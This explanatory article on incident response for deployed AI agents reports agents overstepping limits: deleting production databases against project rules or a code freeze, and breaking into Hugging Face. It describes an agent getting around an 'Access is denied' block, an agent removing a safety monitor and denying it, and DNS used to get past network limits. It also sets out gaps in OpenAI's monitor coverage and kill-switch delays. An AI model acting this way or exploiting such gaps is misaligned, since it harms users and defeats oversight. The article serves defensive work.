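# Incident Response for Deployed AI Systems: Automated Safeguards, Operations Teams and Compliance Functions

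## What an AI incident is and why response is divided by speed

AI incident response means detecting, stopping, investigating and reporting harmful or unauthorised behaviour by an AI system already in use. It grew out of computer security, where organisations have long kept teams and written plans for break-ins and outages. Software now does some of this work, because an AI system can finish doing damage before a person opens the alert. The problem is most serious with agents, which are AI models that use software tools to take a series of actions, such as editing code or running commands, towards a goal.

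PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, lost its main database to an AI agent. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the loss to 24 April 2026, and the company's founder, Jer Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It then searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletion of storage at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent sent Railway one delete command, which Crane writes erased the live database and the backups on the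 same storage volume in nine seconds.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Thirty hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Crane had restored a three-month-old backup, and rental firms were meeting customers whose bookings were no longer in the system. On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

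Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, agrees with Crane's about the command but not about the safeguards. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. He also writes that Railway keeps separate off-site copies, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so the account of what the agent did before the command depends on Crane's word. Crane also relies on a "confession" the agent wrote when he asked it to explain itself, but this is also model output and would need supporting logs to count as evidence of why the agent acted.

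A very similar incident happened earlier, in July 2025. According to social media posts by Jason Lemkin, reported by Fortune (2025), the Replit coding agent he was using deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives during a declared code freeze.

### Incidents, near misses and control incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operator set, whether through attack, misuse or malfunction. The PocketOS case meets both criteria because customers lost service and the agent broke a project rule against unrequested destructive commands. The OECD's public monitor also lists the case as an incident because the harm was real and not just potential, although the explanation in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is AI-generated.

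A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. If the agent had found the over-powerful token and stopped to ask Crane about it, PocketOS would have had a near miss that warned it about its credentials without causing harm.

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance that added a narrower term, "control incident". According to a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review, it means significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The agencies write "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence" but implies no level of capability. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*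 explains that an executive order told federal bodies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

The key word in that definition is "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. On Crane's account the PocketOS deletion fits the wording, although the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents and PocketOS was an ordinary customer. If a stranger had instead planted the delete instruction in a file the agent read, a technique known as prompt injection, the same command and the same loss would fall outside the definition. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga calls this a blind spot. His firm has a commercial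 interest in the matter, but the objection holds for anyone on call, because in the opening minutes nobody knows whether an attacker prompted the agent, and it needs stopping either way.

### Target, tool or source

Who can respond to an AI incident depends on the part the AI system plays in it. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a NIST presentation, proposes two categories. In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone attacks the system by stealing the model, poisoning its training data or feeding it adversarial inputs. In an AI-induced incident, the use or failure of the system causes harm without any breach of its security. This category includes criminal misuse of a working model as well as malfunctions.

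Distinguishing misuse from malfunction helps with response. When an attacker uses AI as a tool, the victim may see only an unusually fast intrusion or a well-written phishing message. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, points out that in some incidents only the attacker may be using AI. The victim then has no model to switch off, but the company that supplies the model may be able to close the attacker's account. When the AI system itself causes the harm, as at PocketOS, its operator can stop it directly if someone notices the problem.

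The same event can be a different kind of incident for each organization involved. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were under evaluation and were not a customer product broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. For OpenAI, the source of the incident was its own AI system, while Hugging Face faced an intrusion.

### The incident cycle

Security teams usually organise their work as a cycle. For two decades the main American reference has been NIST's Special Publication 800-61, first issued in 2004. The older version described four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current Revision 3, ties incident response to the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. According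 to ExecutiveGov's summary, three of these (govern, identify, protect) help an organisation prevent and prepare for incidents, and the other three (detect, respond, recover) cover how it handles a live one.

The October 2026 guidance builds on Revision 3 and sorts its ten practices into five stages, which make a convenient outline of the whole job:

- Prepare: limit what the system can reach, and settle in advance who may stop it.
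- Detect: notice that something is wrong.
- Respond: contain the harm, meaning stop it from continuing or spreading before anyone repairs the cause, and keep the evidence.
- Recover: repair the system and check the controls before restarting it.
- Report: tell affected parties and, where the law requires it, the authorities.

Reporting here means formally notifying a designated body. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes it from information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments.

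The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework, also aligns with Revision 3. It is less certain that Revision 3 will remain adequate for AI. In the workshop programme from NIST (2026), Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argues that every phase of the older cycle needs rethinking when the target is a model or an agent. According to MeriTalk, NIST warned in its report on the workshop that traditional life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Participants feared that agent failures could unfold faster than human responders can react. NIST plans to revise SP 800-61 in response but has set no deadline.

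### Three layers, working at once

The cycle puts tasks in order without assigning them to anyone by speed. In practice the work falls into three layers.

| Layer | Who or what acts | What it can decide | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | Software that engineers configured beforehand, including monitors (programs or second AI models that watch a system's inputs, outputs or actions) | Whether to block a request, suspend a credential or stop an agent, under rules that people wrote earlier | Milliseconds to about a minute |
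| Operations | On-call engineers, security staff and safety staff | Whether the alarm is real, how much of the service to shut down, whether to return to an earlier version | Minutes to hours |
| Compliance | Legal, risk and policy staff | What the event counts as in law, which records to keep, whom to notify and when | Hours to weeks |

This division is a working description drawn from practice, and no published standard sets its boundaries. At a small company, one person may cover two of the layers. At PocketOS, Crane did the operations work himself, and within about 30 hours he had also contacted lawyers and begun documenting events. The automated layer was nearly absent. The agent's prompt contained rules against destructive commands, but rules in a prompt cannot block a command, and Railway's interface ran any deletion that arrived with a valid token.

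The layers run in parallel. Suppose software suspends an agent at 14:00. By 14:10 an engineer is reading its logs, and by 14:40, with the automatic block still in place, a lawyer has told the engineer not to rebuild the affected server until someone has copied it. If the lawyer waited for the engineers to finish, the repair might erase the records.

The layers may also belong to different companies. A provider develops or supplies an AI model or system, and a deployer uses it in its own product or operations. Anthropic and Cursor were providers to PocketOS, the deployer. Railway was neither, but only Railway could have stopped the deletion once the command arrived, and only PocketOS could have said that nobody wanted it. Saul (2026) advises organisations to work through such questions before an incident by drawing up a containment decision tree that covers what a team can isolate without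 breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

### What a delay costs

A simple formula explains why the fastest layer has to decide some things alone:

actions taken before the stop = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

In an illustrative case, an agent performs 100 actions a second, a monitor needs 60 seconds to detect the problem, and shutdown takes another 30. If software decides immediately to shut the agent down, the agent completes 100 × 90 = 9,000 actions. If a person needs 15 minutes to decide, it completes 100 × (60 + 900 + 30) = 99,000 actions, eleven times as many. About nine tenths of these occur while the person is deciding. Eliminating the detection delay would only reduce the total to 93,000.

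A rate of 100 a second is plausible. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or nearly 480 a second. At that rate, the automatic response in the example, delayed by 90 seconds, would have come after about 43,000 files were gone, and the person would have responded about a quarter of an hour after the last deletion.

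The formula counts actions, but the count is a poor measure of harm when some actions do more damage than others. PocketOS lost its database to a single command, and no plausible improvement in detection would have caught it. Changing the action itself helps in such cases. Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as they already were in its dashboard. This gives a person time to decide after the agent has acted, so the response to a mistaken deletion no longer has to be faster than the agent.

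Automated systems could do damage faster than people could respond well before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes, or close to $10 million a minute. Staff had installed new code on its order-routing servers but missed one of the eight, and obsolete code on that server flooded the market with orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, in its 2013 order against the firm, counted more than 4 million trades, which works out at about 1,500 a second. Knight's systems had sent 97 internal emails pointing to an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the losses worse.

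### Why the software playbook does not transfer intact

At Knight, the stray orders had no useful purpose, and the difficulty was finding and stopping their source. With an AI system, it is often harder to tell which actions are harmful. Railway accepted the PocketOS deletion because, as Abdelwahab writes, the request looked the same as one from a deployment script. Developers delete storage volumes every day, but this deletion was harmful because the volume held live data and nobody had asked for its removal. A filter based only on the command would have to block legitimate work or let the accident through. Likewise, a chatbot's reply may be harmless to one user and feed another's delusions while all server health checks pass.

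Variation between runs makes it harder for engineers to find a fault and test the repair. Conventional software usually fails in the same way again when given the same input and state. A language model typically picks its words partly at random, and an agent's path also depends on what its tools return. Suppose an agent takes a destructive step once in 1,000 runs. A team that tests the agent 1,000 times without fixing it still has a 37% chance of seeing no failure, since 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.37. Lowering that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 runs.

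The other difficulty is that side effects build up across every tool the agent touches. Engineers can often undo a bad software release by rollback, which means returning to an earlier version known to work. Rolling back a model or a prompt does not restore files an agent has deleted or unsend its messages. An agent may also cause more side effects while trying to fix a mistake. Abdelwahab says agents tend to keep going after a mistake, where a person would stop and ask. His company has its own conduct to defend, but the PocketOS deletion did begin as an attempted fix. When Crane restored PocketOS's data from a three-month-old backup, his newest customers were missing from the database but remained in Stripe, the payment service, which kept billing them for accounts that no longer existed.

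## Automated detection and blocking in milliseconds to seconds

An agent's side effects are hard to reverse, so the most useful automatic checks run before the agent acts. An operator can put checks at several points between a user's message and the finished task, and different information is available at each point.

A customer asks an online shop's AI support agent why a refund has not arrived. The agent opens the customer's ticket, looks up the account and writes a reply, but someone has planted an instruction in the ticket to email the account details to an outside address. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) use a similar case in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* and point out that neither opening a ticket nor answering a query breaks a rule by itself, and that the violation lies in the sequence.

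### From the prompt to the tool call

An input classifier, a small model that scores text for signs of attack or prohibited use, checks the customer's message before the main model processes it. The classifier can let the message through, refuse it or send it to a stricter check. Here the message is a polite question about a refund, and the classifier rightly lets it through. The attack is in the ticket, which the agent fetches a moment later, so a classifier that runs only on user messages never checks it. The shop could also run the classifier on every document and tool result, but that takes more compute and produces more false refusals, since a customer's complaint about a phishing email contains much of the same text as the phishing email.

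The main model then writes its answer piece by piece, and a second classifier can score the text as it is written and stop it partway. This works well for a chatbot, where the harm may be in the text itself. However, the user may already have read some of the harmful text by then, unless the operator briefly delays displaying it. In the refund case, the classifier would probably not flag the text, because it contains a name, an address and an order number, all of which belong in a support email.

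An output filter reads the finished text and can alter it, for example by masking a card number. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a filter can find a social security number in an email but cannot detect that the agent read confidential deal data before sending the email.

The tool-call permission check runs before a model's proposed call is carried out. Software outside the model compares the call (which tool, with which arguments, on whose authority) with a list of rules. It can allow the call, deny it, change it (for example, by making a permanent deletion reversible) or hold it until a person approves. The check is usually a simple lookup that takes milliseconds, and unlike the rules in the PocketOS agent's prompt, it can block a command.

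Permission rules usually ignore what the agent did earlier. Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent allowed to read a database and send email has the permissions it needs to leak the database. The support agent needs both permissions for its job, so a rule that only checks whether it may send email will let the malicious message through. A narrower rule that lets the agent email only the address on the customer's account would stop this attack without an AI model.

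Kaptein and colleagues propose a more general remedy, a policy that calculates the probability of a violation from the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation. Under such a policy, an agent could send outside email until it opened a restricted file. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. All three authors are affiliated with a company, Kyvvu. Someone still has to write down which sequences of steps are forbidden. Sending every doubtful call to a person does not avoid that work, because a large fleet of agents produces more requests than people can properly review.

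### Monitors that read the whole trajectory

A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results during a task. A trajectory monitor is usually a second language model with a prompt describing the misbehaviour to look for. In the refund case, its input would include both the planted line and the outgoing email, so it could connect them.

An incident with a coding agent that OpenAI used internally shows why the sequence of calls matters. According to IT Brief Australia, the agent hit an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It obscured suspicious content and built a payload in small steps, none obviously wrong on its own, before it switched to an approach that respected the restriction. A safeguard that checked each call separately could have allowed every step. OpenAI concluded that its developer prompt had encouraged the behaviour, and rewording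 the prompt made similar incidents less common but did not eliminate them.

Researchers test monitors on agents that have been told to pursue a hidden task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by having an agent secretly pursue a side task while carrying out an ordinary software task. The monitor received the transcript and the main task, but not the instructions for the side task, and returned a probability that the run deserved a flag. METR set the threshold so that the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of innocent runs. A lower threshold would catch more side tasks but also interrupt more innocent runs, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

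What the monitor reads also affects its accuracy. In the tests reported in *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that saw only an agent's tool calls and final answers performed moderately. Monitors that saw only the model's written reasoning did significantly better, and monitors that saw everything did better still. The advantage of seeing the reasoning depends on models continuing to reason in text that a monitor can follow. OpenAI writes on its alignment blog that it already monitors reasoning in its internal agent deployments. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that detection accuracy varied with how strong the agent's model was relative to the monitor's, so an operator who upgrades the agent needs to retest the monitor.

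A trajectory monitor can pause an agent only if it runs while the agent is working, and many run afterwards. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement at frontier AI companies, where monitors review transcripts of internal agents and people examine whatever is flagged. This can uncover slow sabotage, but it would have come too late to stop a nine-second deletion. Software that must pause an agent needs a yes-or-no result, while a grade is more useful for reviewing finished work. Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) scores whole trajectories from 1 to 10 by severity.

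A monitor also misses anything that doesn't appear in the transcript, such as the later effects of a script that the agent left running. Because the monitor is also a language model reading untrusted text, the line planted in the support ticket could contain a second instruction addressed to it.

### Cheap checks on everything, costly checks on what they flag

Reading whole trajectories takes a lot of compute. If a monitor rereads the full transcript after every step of a 100-step task with steps of equal length, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps' worth of text to review 100. Storing the results of earlier reading reduces the compute needed, and so does waiting until the task ends, though waiting delays any alarm. OpenAI has estimated that continuous monitoring takes about 20% extra compute.

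Operators therefore often arrange checks in a cascade. A cheap check runs on all traffic and a costly one runs only on what the cheap one flags:

average added cost = cost of cheap check + (share flagged × cost of costly check)

Suppose the first check adds 0.5% to the compute needed to answer a request, and the second adds 25% but runs only on the 2% of requests that the first flags. The average added compute is 0.5% + (0.02 × 25%) = 1%, a twenty-fifth of what running the second check on everything would add. The weakness is that harmful requests missed by the first check never reach the second. If the first catches 98% of harmful requests and the second catches 95% of those, the pair catches about 93%. Engineers can set a low threshold for flagging in the first check, because a false flag there only triggers the second check and the user never notices it.

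Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard its Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content, used a language model to generate training examples from it, and trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check responses as they stream out. In its 2025 paper, Anthropic reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

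The 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, evaluates each response together with the prompt that produced it, since a response can look harmless in isolation. Lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a stage that uses more compute. The system also uses probes, small classifiers that need very little compute because they use numbers the main model has already computed while generating text. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. It also reported a 40-fold reduction in compute, measured against its own more compute-intensive version of the new classifier rather than the 2025 system. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, 0.38% comes to 3,800 extra refusals and 0.05% to 500.

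These are a developer's measurements of its own product, and they concern forbidden content. The command that deleted PocketOS's database contained none.

### AIR: detection, repair and a new rule

Most automatic checks only block or raise an alarm. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes software that also directs the repair and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. The software, called AIR for Agent Incident Response, runs inside the agent's working loop. Its rules have three parts: a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes in plain language what counts as an incident, and a remediate part that describes what to do about it.

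In the paper's example, use of the tool that runs Python code triggers a check for a copy of a sensitive file in an unprotected directory. If the check finds one, the remediation is to delete the copy and then confirm that no other sensitive files remain exposed in the working directory.

At run time, the agent plans a step, executes the code and receives the result. AIR then finds the rules triggered by the Python tool and prompts the agent with each check, the current environment state and some recent context. If the agent judges that an incident has occurred, AIR instructs it to carry out the remediation with its own tools and abandon the original task.

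The last stage is eradication, which in incident response means removing the cause. AIR collects the agent's plan, the tool call, the resulting state and the check that the incident triggered. It then has the agent use them to write a guardrail rule. In the example, the new rule blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into user-level folders. It applies to later tasks as soon as the agent produces a plan, before any tool runs.

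Unlike the original, the new rule does not mention sensitivity, so it would block copying a harmless template from a system directory but allow a plan to copy a payroll file from a shared drive. A developer would want to read such a rule before relying on it.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three types of agent, all running OpenAI's GPT-5: a coding agent, an embodied agent that handles objects in a simulated household, and a web-browsing agent. The incident counts below are sums of the paper's results for each risk category, and the percentages are shares of the incidents that occurred.

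| | Code agent | Household agent | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky tasks | 750 | 250 | 210 |
| Tasks that led to an incident | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Incidents detected | 542 (96%) | 143 (100%) | 44 (94%) |
| Incidents repaired | 122 of 122 repairable | 134 (94%) | 43 (91%) |
| Effective guardrail rule written | 535 (94%) | 138 (97%) | 43 (91%) |
| Check time | 6.9 s | 8.6 s | 11.7 s |
| Response time (containment and recovery) | 10.5 s | 22.2 s | 25.9 s |
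| Eradication time (writing the new rule) | 49.3 s | 94.0 s | 36.3 s |

AIR's check and response together take 17 to 38 seconds, far less than an on-call engineer would need. But the check begins after the step has finished, when the harm may already be done. The paper treats repair as impossible in 18 of the code agent's 25 risk categories, so only 122 of the 567 incidents count towards the repair figure. One of the 18 is deleting sensitive files, where AIR detected all eight deletions but could not restore any of the files. At PocketOS, a system of this kind could at best have reported the loss and blocked another.

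The detection counts are also less reliable for subtle faults than for copied files, where AIR caught 14 of 14. For one type of programming bug, a missing default case, the paper lists 30 incidents and more successful eradications (25) than detections (19). Xiao and colleagues say the detection count is low because the agent often failed to write the buggy code, but this conflicts with their definition of the 30 as tasks that led to an actual incident.

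AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, 50 for the household agent and 35 for the browser agent, though the browser agent finished only 8 of its 35. The paper reports no equivalent test for the code agent, the type most like the one at PocketOS. The checks increased the average time for safe tasks from 27 to 40 seconds for the household agent and from 65 to 91 seconds for the browser agent. To reduce the delay, Xiao and colleagues suggest running the full check only when the code contains a risky pattern, such as a file-removal command, or giving the check to a small, fast model working in parallel.

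A more serious weakness is that the suspected agent performs both the check and the repair. In these experiments, the researchers gave GPT-5 risky instructions but no reason to hide that it had followed them. An agent hijacked by planted text might answer the check with that same text still in its context. Kaptein and colleagues describe guardrails inside an agent's own process as self-regulation, because an agent that can write code can in principle write code that bypasses them. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a case from inside OpenAI in which an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning. They suggest that the agent report its confidence, so that AIR can pass doubtful cases to a person or a second checker.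 This would help when an honest agent is unsure, but not when an agent's reports are false.

The success rates also come from tests on anticipated kinds of incidents. The researchers wrote the rules from each dataset's description of its risks, then tested them on tasks from the same categories. They note that a qualitatively different risk usually needs a new rule. When GPT-5 wrote the rules without human correction, detection fell to 85% for the code agent, 96% for the household agent and 89% for the browser agent. Some of its rules were too narrow, such as one about metal forks in microwaves that would miss other dangerous objects. Others prescribed impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. The written repair steps seem to matter, since repairs succeeded less often when the researchers removed the steps and left the agent to improvise.

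### How much of the traffic a monitor reads

A detection rate applies only to activity that reaches the monitor. Outside researchers have measured how much activity does so at OpenAI, for agents used internally but not for customer products. OpenAI's monitor is an AI model that reviews what these agents do and flags signs of misalignment (behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions) for people to examine. In March 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its coding agents' traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mainly in bespoke or local setups.

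An employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then worked inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), the pair had access to OpenAI's codebase and the monitor's prompts, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They studied the system as it existed on and before 21 July, and did not evaluate changes OpenAI was already making.

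CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that between 75% and 94% of the traffic from internal agents was eligible for monitoring, counting only models of GPT-5.5's strength or above. OpenAI intended eligible traffic to reach a monitor, but errors, overload or bugs could still stop some of it, as Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) explains. The estimate covers only traffic through OpenAI's Responses API and leaves out agents on an internal research service whose size METR could not determine. When the exercise began, the monitor did not cover training runs that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

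Traffic that is eligible for monitoring can still go unmonitored, as happened with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. METR estimated that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible. But the monitor skipped compaction, when an agent condenses its memory to make room for more work, and METR estimated that this left roughly 10% of the eligible traffic unmonitored between May and July. Together, these estimates imply that the monitor covered about 89% of internal Codex traffic (0.992 × 0.9). OpenAI's staff had found this gap before the exercise and fixed it while the researchers were there.

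An agent could also delay the monitor's check indefinitely by continuing to act, because the monitor ran only when the agent handed control back to its user. The researchers found an exploit that would hide hundreds of recent actions, and two settings that turned monitoring off for new agents, although the monitor might catch an agent changing those settings. Agents could probably also construct inputs that made the monitor fail. The result would then depend on whether the system fails closed, meaning that it denies requests by default when a safeguard stops working. The monitor seemed dependable in ordinary operation. Bot Mutiny reports an error rate below 0.2%, and with minor exceptions the monitor received the full trajectory that the agent saw.

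OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim. OpenAI also had the right to redact the public account. Even so, the exercise gives reason to be careful with coverage percentages, which describe ordinary traffic. An agent trying to avoid the monitor could take all of its actions in the unmonitored tenth. The researchers did not have enough access to check whether any agent had done this. Their figure for the compaction gap was also uncertain because OpenAI had not logged the data needed to calculate it. An operator can avoid that problem by recording the monitor's verdict next to every action in the log and counting the actions that have none.

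## Automated shutdown of a running system

A check that blocks one tool call leaves the agent running and able to try another route, as OpenAI's internal coding agent did after its "Access is denied" error. To stop an agent, an operator has to take away something it needs for every further step, such as the model's output, its credentials, its network connection or the machine it runs on. A control that does this on a single order is often called a kill switch. It is useful when an operator no longer trusts an agent but cannot say which of its next actions would do harm. It also stops the agent's legitimate work.

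A stop order may have to reach many servers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that a company can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many of them and have no single off switch.

### How OpenAI's Control Room stops a job

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service for stopping AI work on its research infrastructure. It covers training, evaluation and data processing inside the company, and does not cover customer products. Control Room connects two existing systems. The workload is the code for a particular job, which researchers write and run. The inference engine is the software that runs a model on graphics processors to produce output. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's post, gives the sequence:

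1. A researcher starts a job, such as an evaluation. The job's code registers with Control Room and links itself to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe to run.
2. Control Room records the job and returns an identifier.
3. The code attaches this identifier to every request for model output.
4. Before fulfilling a request, the engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If it does, the model generates a response.
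5. A person or a monitor orders a stop, and Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
6. The job's code can go on sending requests, but Control Room denies permission and the engine produces nothing.

A job may use several models on many engines. CIOL explains that all the job's requests carry the same identifier, so one order cuts off the whole job.

OpenAI built the stop into the inference layer rather than into each job's own code. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the company considered job code a poor place for a critical safeguard because different teams write it and change it often. A bug in one team's work could produce a job that ignored the order. The inference layer has far fewer code paths, and they are uniform. Placing the check there also keeps it outside the code that an agent is most likely to be able to edit.

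OpenAI says model output can continue for up to 35 seconds after Control Room receives a stop order. It attributes the delay to a cache, which stores permissions temporarily to help the system handle the volume of requests. If an engine receives 200 requests a second for one job, checking each request would take 7,000 queries in 35 seconds, while one stored permission could cover them all. But a permission stored just before the stop order remains usable until it expires, and a job spread over hundreds of engines stops completely only when the last engine stops. At the 100 actions a second of the earlier example, a 35-second delay allows 3,500 more actions.

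OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. That would presumably require either a fresh check on every request or a way to cancel stored permissions on all engines at once.

### The cost of failing closed

If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines deny all requests until it is working again, according to The Indian Express. Without this rule, an agent could escape control by crashing the service. But every research job now depends on one service. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and no job could get output during that time, even if the engines were working. An attacker who could not get past the check might still halt OpenAI's research by overloading Control Room.

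An earlier outage, which did not involve a fail-closed check, gives some idea of how a fault in a central system spreads. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change to a cluster that mainly managed low-priority work but also some models serving customers. Requests to one model failed more often for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search function had more errors for about 35 minutes.

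The cache may reduce this problem. If engines honour stored permissions while Control Room is down, an interruption of a few seconds could pass unnoticed. Removing the cache would then make stops faster, but every brief fault would also cause a halt.

At the time of the announcement, the fail-closed rule already applied to research on OpenAI's frontier models, and the company expected to extend it to its other research within days. Such a rule is easy to adopt in research because a halted experiment can usually wait.

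### What the stop order does not reach

The 35 seconds start when the order arrives, so they exclude the time needed to detect a problem and decide what to do. In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to contact an outside chatbot. CIOL reports that the monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes later and that the run continued for roughly two and a half hours after that. A 35-second stop would be less than half a percent of those two periods combined.

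In early September, The Next Web (2026) reported that people still decided on each stop, and that OpenAI eventually aimed for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases. OpenAI has since allowed a software monitor to order some stops itself under Control Room, depending on the details and severity of what it finds. This makes false alarms more harmful. OpenAI has not published how many stops its monitors have ordered or how many were mistaken.

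A stop order also has to name the right jobs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's July evaluation had set up unauthorised channels to communicate with each other. Stopping one job in such a group would leave the others running.

The job's own code can keep running after a stop. For example, a script that the agent has already started might keep deleting files without further output from the model. The code could also contact a model that Control Room does not govern, much as the agent in September reached an outside chatbot. Like a rollback, a stop does not undo the agent's past actions.

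The system works only if every engine checks for permission. OpenAI runs continuous automated searches for engines that bypass Control Room, but CIOL notes that the company has published no independent security assessment or performance test, so the 35-second figure comes only from OpenAI. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, has argued that software controls also depend on the hardware beneath them carrying out their commands. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports his proposal to build real-time kill switches into the computing clusters.

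OpenAI says it already has separate, more centralised infrastructure for taking down models in ChatGPT and its other public services. Taking down a deployed model cuts off every customer who uses it, so it is a much blunter action than stopping a single research job.

### Other places to cut

Most companies that deploy agents do not run the model themselves, so they have no inference engine to control. They can cut an agent off at other points, and what the agent can still do depends on which point they choose.

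| Point of control | What the cut removes | What the agent or its code can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | Model output that passes through the gateway | Run scripts already started; use a model reached by another route |
| Tool permissions and credentials | Authority to use particular tools and data | Continue reasoning; use a credential the operator does not know about |
| Network access | Contact with other systems | Alter or delete files on its own machine |
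| Host machine | Everything running on that machine | Continue through subagents or cloud jobs elsewhere |

The security company CrowdStrike announced its AI Kill Switch in November 2026, promising to terminate an agent "at its root, where it runs". According to the same press release, the product stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". A model gateway is a server that relays traffic between a company's agents and the models they use, and the endpoint is the computer itself. At launch, the product appears to have stopped an agent's traffic with the model but not yet terminated the agent on the machine. It also keeps the agent from relaunching on chosen machines and cuts its access to the company network.

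An authorised administrator has to trigger the switch, so the agent keeps running until that person acts. Other vendors let software decide. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions a Trust3 AI product that can trigger a stop when an agent's security score drops below a set threshold. Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than identifying in time which one to stop.

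Microsoft's approach, announced on 19 October 2026, focuses on what an agent may do. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) describes Dynamic Permissions, which give an agent only the authority it needs for an approved task and withdraw it when the task ends. The agent's identity is separate from that of the employee it works for, so security staff can suspend the agent while the employee continues working.

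Revoking an agent's permissions does not cancel credentials it has picked up elsewhere. If PocketOS had suspended its agent's account a minute before the deletion, Railway would still have accepted the token the agent had found. To be sure the agent is cut off, an operator has to revoke every credential it could have read, which may break other programs that use them.

Cutting off an agent's network access works even when nobody knows which credentials the agent holds, if the cut leaves no gaps. The September agent got out through DNS because a restriction on its training environment was incomplete. According to The Insider, OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models and resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. Few customer products could work this way. A support agent, for example, cannot look up an order without a network connection.

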